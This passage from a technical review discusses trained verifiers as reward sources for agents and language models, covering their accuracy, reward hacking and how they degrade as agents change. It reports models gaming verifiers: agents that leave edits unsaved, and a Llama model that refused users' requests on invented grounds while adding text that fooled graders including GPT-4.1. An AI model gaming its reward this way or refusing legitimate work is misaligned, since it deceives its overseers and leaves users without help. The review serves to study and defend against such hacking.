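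OpenHands found that its verifier's accuracy depended heavily on the training labels. It measured how often the verifier scored a real success above a real failure, where 0.5 is chance. Versions trained only on benchmark attempts, typically labelled by automated tests, scored 0.45 to 0.48 on work for actual users. Training on whether users accepted the code raised this to 0.58, and training on whether the code survived in the project raised it to 0.69. These signals were available for only about 4% to 6% of the work, so the team also trained the verifier to predict 24 features of each attempt, such as whether the agent had misunderstood the request. A developer who budgets only for cheap benchmark labels could end up with a verifier that does no better than chance on real work.

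In OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), the small model monitors the agent at work and can stop a run or trigger a retry, while separate agents review the resulting code and test how it behaves. The cheap small model filters out bad attempts before people and the slower agents spend time on them.

DeepSeek trained a verifier because existing models often accepted mathematical proofs with obvious flaws. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with proofs that experts had scored as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). In RL, the verifier earned 1 − |s′ − s| for giving a score of s′ when the expert's score was s, if it used the right format. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason.

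To close it, the researchers also had experts score the verifier's written analyses, and they trained a second model to judge whether the faults an analysis reported were real. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's score. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in scoring proofs. Because the same model's score was part of the reward, some of the increase may come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the model scores highly even if they are no better.

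The two models together could then label new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and the second model checks any faults it reports. If the second model confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

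Verification takes a large share of the compute needed to run DeepSeek's finished system. For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times, producing 4,096 verdicts per problem before it revises any proof. After training, DeepSeek uses one model to write and check the proofs rather than a separate, smaller verifier.

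## Trained verifiers as rewards and on newer models' work

Tests on recorded attempts leave out two things that happen when a verifier is in use. When its verdicts serve as rewards, training pushes the agent towards whatever the verifier accepts. The verifier also has to judge work from new agents and on new tasks that appear after the developer has collected its training data.

### How training finds a verifier's mistakes

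Suppose an agent has to edit a document and save it, and a passive verifier accepts any attempt whose last screenshot shows the right text. In eight attempts, the agent succeeds once, twice makes the edit without saving, and visibly fails five times. The verifier accepts three of the eight, the success and both unsaved edits. Under GRPO, each accepted attempt gets an advantage of 1.29 and each rejected one gets −0.77, so each of the two unsaved edits is reinforced as strongly as the one real success. If training continues this way, the attempts might change as follows.

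| Stage | Real successes | Unsaved edits | Visible failures | Attempts accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 5 | 38% | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| Later | 2 | 4 | 2 | 75% | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| End | 1 | 7 | 0 | 100% | 7 of 7 (100%) |

At first the agent improves, because real successes also earn rewards. But the unsaved edit is more common, so training reinforces it more often, and it can replace the real success. Once the verifier accepts every attempt, all the rewards are equal and GRPO has no signal to train on. The verifier hasn't changed, and it would still accept only 29% of the failures among the original attempts. In this problem, which researchers call reward hacking, the reward rises while the performance it is supposed to measure stalls or falls.

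Experimental results differ on how often this happens. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes some experiments in which RL tolerated up to 20% noise in the verdicts and any hacking came from the starting model, and others in which RL amplified even a trace of hacking. The kind of error probably matters, because a verifier that always accepts unsaved files favors a particular habit, while one that accepts failures at random does not. In the paper's own experiments, hacking increased when the same wrong answer worked across many prompts, and giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect. The paper recommends that audits look for accepted errors that the model already makes on many prompts.

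A more accurate verifier helps a model keep improving for longer during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two verifiers that score written answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria. The weaker one agreed with a panel of reference models on 76% to 82% of criteria, and the stronger one on 92%. The model trained with the weaker verifier peaked after 200 steps, while the one trained with the stronger verifier was still improving when training ended. On the medical questions, the weaker verifier's rate of wrongly credited criteria started near 39% and rose by about 25 points during training. The rise was similar for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

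### A controlled experiment at Meta and Yale

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when small trained verifiers supply the rewards. They studied written responses to users' requests, not agents' work. They treated the open model gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" and had it score responses from 0 to 9. They then used about 164,000 of these scores to train verifiers built on Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

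Some verifiers learned to output only the score. Others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and scores, then went through RL with a reward of 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where ŝ is the verifier's score and s is the gold-standard score, so a score that is off by three earns 0.89. The verifiers then provided the rewards for training three other models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout training, gpt-oss-120b also scored the models' responses to 1,000 held-out requests.

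The models ended up with nearly perfect scores from the verifier that trained them, whether or not that verifier reasoned. But every model trained with a non-reasoning verifier eventually got poor gold-standard scores, and a larger verifier only delayed the decline. The gold-standard scores of models trained with reasoning verifiers kept improving, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

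The verifiers' agreement with gpt-oss-120b before this training would not have predicted the result. The table gives agreement as 100 times Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance.

| Verifier | Agreement | Gold-standard scores of the models it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, given criteria for each request | 89.7 | Low by the end |
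| 8B, reasoning, RL only | 86.0 | Low by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then RL | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then RL | 89.3 | High |

A developer who chose the verifier with the highest agreement would have picked the 14-billion-parameter one with criteria, which was one of the failures. Longer reasoning also helped. An 8-billion-parameter verifier that wrote about 43 tokens before each score led to more hacking than one that wrote about 200, and the one that wrote about 980 gave the best results.

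But when Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring responses, they found that these were also reward hacking. In all of the more than 100 responses they inspected, the Llama model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning verifier refused the user's request on invented grounds and added text that led verifiers to treat the refusal as correct. They tried several rewrites of gpt-oss-120b's instructions, but it was still fooled. The trick also worked on a public benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as the verifier, where the small Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

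Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning verifiers are more effective, but this holds only when gpt-oss-120b does the scoring. Either kind would have served users badly. The difference between training methods is more useful to know. Verifiers that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning led to responses that gpt-oss-120b also overrated, while those trained by RL alone led to responses that only the verifier itself overrated. It is plausible that imitation passes on the teacher's weaknesses along with its skill. If so, checking a verifier trained on a stronger model's traces against that model can miss the worst errors.

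An agent's work is harder to fake because persuasive text can't create a missing file. But a passive verifier that reads the agent's reasoning and final message can be persuaded in the same way.

### Rewards for computer-use agents

The experiments with agents have produced more encouraging results, but over shorter training runs or with fewer checks for hacking. Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on about 6,000 synthetic tasks from AgentSynth, using a different prompted verifier for the reward in each run. Before training, the agent succeeded on 22.4% of 361 OSWorld tasks (about 81). Training with any of the verifiers raised that rate. VAGEN raised it most, to 34.3% (about 124 tasks), compared with 30.5% (about 110) for ProRe.

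In this experiment, verifiers that were more accurate on fixed attempts generally worked better as rewards. The three methods that look only at the final screenshot were the least accurate and produced the weakest agents. The experiment used only prompted verifiers, so it can't show whether a dedicated one would do as well. It also didn't measure whether the verifiers accepted more failed attempts as training went on.

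A trained verifier has supplied the reward for a web agent. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on live websites, with GPT-4.1 as the default verifier. A typical run needs 43,200 verdicts, which cost about $545, or 1.3 cents each. The paper reports that a distilled 8-billion-parameter verifier matched the proprietary model's performance without that cost. This shows that a small verifier can replace a large one, but it doesn't show that either is hard to exploit. On desktops, VeriCUA's trained verifier was only slightly better than the prompted version as a source of rewards.

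### SeekJudge and the rule-based reward

Wan and colleagues compared using a trained verifier as the reward with using OSWorld's own executable checkers. Their system, SeekJudge, turns a trajectory into a text timeline that records what each action hit and what changed on the screen. A controlling component reads the timeline and sends focused queries about single screenshots for up to eight rounds. It then scores the whole attempt on seven scales, such as how much of the task is complete and how reliable the evidence of success is, and assigns each step to one of nine classes.

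Wan and colleagues trained one 9-billion-parameter model to fill every role in this system, using about 45,000 examples recorded while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash ran the same procedure. The training took about 41 hours on eight GPUs. People had written the goals of the underlying 10,905 tasks, so SeekJudge tests the use of synthetic verdicts and reasoning rather than synthetic tasks. A separate small model, fitted to labelled attempts, converts the scales into one score. For RL, Wan and colleagues fitted this small model to about 1,000 attempts labelled by OSWorld's checkers, so the reward still depended partly on those checkers.

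The reward for an attempt with N steps is

R = S + (2/N) Σ s_k,

where S is the score for the whole attempt and s_k, which ranges from −0.15 to +0.15, depends on the class of step k. Unlike a reward of 1 or 0, this can rank eight failed attempts at the same task, so GRPO can learn from a group with no successes.

Wan and colleagues trained two agents separately on Chrome, presentation and operating-system tasks. The table gives average success on the test tasks, measured by OSWorld's checkers. CUAJudge and OS-Themis are verifiers from other teams that return only yes or no.

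| Source of the reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's checkers | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge | 28.0% | 31.6% |

Training with SeekJudge as the reward beat training with the rule-based checkers by an average of 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.15, even though the checkers also graded the test. The claim to "match or surpass" rule-based reward is fair for these tasks. Most of the lead comes from UI-TARS, though, and the lead of about 1.5 points for Qwen could be noise.

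The training sets had only 12 to 24 tasks per application, and agents rewarded by the checkers did best on the training tasks but not on new ones. They may have learned those few tasks too narrowly. On presentation tasks, a yes-or-no version of SeekJudge also beat the checkers, by 35.9% to 30.4%, so SeekJudge's lead doesn't come only from its graded score. A version with the score fitted only to other benchmarks still reached 36.5% on the same tasks, so fitting the score to the checkers' labels doesn't explain the lead either.

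None of the RL runs used an untrained model inside SeekJudge, so the benefit to RL of training the verifier is unknown. On AgentRewardBench's recorded attempts, the same procedure reached 46.3% precision with an untrained Qwen3-VL-8B and 74.2% with the trained model. Training may not account for the whole difference, because the trained model started from a newer Qwen model. Still, a reward with 46% precision would probably have been much easier to exploit.

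Wan and colleagues also measured hacking directly, by grading the same training attempts with both the verifier and OSWorld's checkers. The table shows how much Qwen3-VL-8B's pass rate under each rose over 75 training steps, in percentage points.

| Source of the reward | Rise according to the verifier | Rise according to the checkers | Unconfirmed rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 |
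| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

Some of the unconfirmed attempts may be successes that the checkers wrongly rejected, but that is unlikely to explain a 25-point rise. OS-Themis was the hardest to exploit, apparently because it was so strict. At the start, it accepted 16.9 percentage points fewer attempts than the checkers did. This strictness also held back training, and the agent trained with OS-Themis improved only about half as much as the one trained with SeekJudge.

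SeekJudge's figure of 4.2 points is reassuring, but it comes from a run of only 75 steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the rapid change came only after 700 steps. The two kinds of training are too different to compare step for step, but a longer run with SeekJudge could give a worse result.

### Changing the verifier along with the agent

One defense is to keep training the verifier on the agent's latest attempts, with correct labels. In the example above, someone would label the unsaved edits as failures, and the updated verifier would learn to look for evidence of saving. *WebRL* (2024) trained web agents with a separate reward model and generated new tasks from the agent's failures. Hu and colleagues write in their survey that WebRL trained this reward model on the current agent's attempts, so that it kept up as the agent changed. But *WebAgent-R1* (2025) describes the reward model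 only as an additional model that labels new data generated by GPT-4, so it isn't clear how closely the updates followed the agent. Hu and colleagues consider keeping a verifier reliable through long training an open problem.

Related work in 2026 comes mostly from outside computer use. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes a method in which the robot's controller, a simulator and a reward model improve one another over several rounds. It also suggests scoring attempts with both the verifier used in training and a panel of verifiers not used to train the controller. An agent that has only learned to satisfy its own verifier should fail the panel's test. The panel needs to include different kinds of evidence, though, because Liu and colleagues' hacked responses fooled GPT-4.1 as well as the models involved in training.

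*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses audits of the model's answers to correct the training without changing the verifier. In one language model, reward was rising while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the decline in correctness.

All of these defenses need some verdicts that are more reliable than the verifier's own. If the same teacher labels the new attempts and also mistakes the agent's trick for success, retraining will make the verifier more confident in accepting the trick. People can supply better labels, but OSReward's labelling took 47 minutes per attempt. At that rate, checking 50 accepted attempts would take about 39 hours. The measured share of real successes would have a margin of error of up to 14 points either way. Comparing two such checks would probably reveal a 25-point rise in false acceptances like CUAJudge's, but not a 4-point rise like SeekJudge's. The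 50 attempts should come from the latest version of the agent, since older versions may not use the new trick.

### Attempts by newer models

A verifier can also become less accurate as agents change, even if no one trains an agent against it. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how well trained verifiers handle responses from newer models, responses from older models, and questions not in their training data. They used mathematics and multiple-choice questions rather than agents' tasks. The verifier saw two answers by the same model, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one.

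They divided nine models into an older group, which got 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems right, and a newer group, which got 42% to 50%. They trained three verifiers, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on answers from one group or the other. They trained each verifier with SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of good and bad outputs, or both. The three verifiers and three training methods give nine cases for most comparisons. The table summarises the mathematics results, in percentage points of accuracy.

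| Comparison | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on older answers: newer answers minus older answers | −3.6 | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Judging newer answers: trained on newer minus trained on older | +4.1 | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Judging older answers: trained on newer minus trained on older | −1.1 | −3.3 to +2.1 |
| New questions minus questions seen in training | −4.9 | −10.2 to +0.6 |

Every verifier trained on older answers did worse on newer ones. Newer answers don't seem inherently harder to judge, because eight of the nine verifiers trained on them did better on newer answers than on older ones. Training on newer answers improved performance on them in all nine cases, and performance on older answers usually fell only slightly. A developer who can collect only one set of answers should therefore prefer newer ones.

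The largest average loss came from unfamiliar questions, even though they were from the same collection as the training questions. The 24-billion-parameter verifier lost the most. This supports training verifiers on a wide variety of tasks, which is where task synthesis could help most, and testing them on tasks they never saw in training.

These results may not carry over to agents. The older and newer groups differ in size as well as date, and the newest model is from March 2025. The test also can't measure leniency, because one of the two answers is always right. The evidence from agents is mixed. AgentRM worked well with a larger agent and OS-Shepherd worked well on unfamiliar benchmarks, but VeriCUA's gains were mostly smaller outside OSWorld. None of these studies separates the effect of newer agents from that of new software or tasks.

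### Keeping a verifier up to date

Continuing to train the existing verifier on new attempts is the update that takes the fewest resources. Singh and colleagues tried this with DPO on the mathematics questions, but their numbers don't support their conclusion that it removes most of the advantage of training a new verifier only on newer answers.

For the Llama verifier, continued training shrank the accuracy gap between newer and older answers from 5.5 points to 2.9 and raised accuracy on older answers by 0.7. Accuracy on newer answers must therefore have risen by 5.5 − 2.9 + 0.7 = 3.3 points, which is the figure the paper gives for the remaining advantage of starting again. The same calculation matches the paper's figures for the other two verifiers, to within rounding, so the paper seems to have mislabeled the gain from continued training as the remaining advantage. The next table uses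 the corrected reading and shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the verifier trained only on older answers.

| Verifier | Newer answers: new verifier | Newer answers: continued training | Older answers: new verifier | Older answers: continued training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +7.0 | +3.3 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Ministral-8B | +4.3 | about 0 | +0.7 | −1.1 |
| Mistral-24B | +4.4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −1.7 |

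On this reading, continued training gave one verifier about half of the available improvement and the others little or none. Retraining from the base model looks better, at least with this recipe.

A developer can also restart training on a mixture of old and new attempts, which should protect accuracy on older agents' work, though Singh and colleagues didn't test this. It takes more computing time because the training set grows with every update. If each update adds one batch of data, five updates of continued training process five batches, while retraining on everything each time processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. SeekJudge's training took about 330 GPU-hours. If each batch took that long, at a hypothetical $1 per GPU-hour, the ten extra batches would cost about $3,300. That is less than the hypothetical $8,000 for 200 human labels, so a developer who is already paying for fresh labels can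 probably afford to keep the old data. Using only a sample of the old attempts would cost less.

Any update to the verifier also changes how success is measured. If an agent's success rate rises from 40% to 45% just after a developer replaces the verifier, the new verifier may simply be more lenient. Rejudging the old agent's saved attempts with the new verifier would show how much of the rise comes from the change of verifier. This takes little work with a passive verifier, but an interactive one would need the old end states as well as the recordings.
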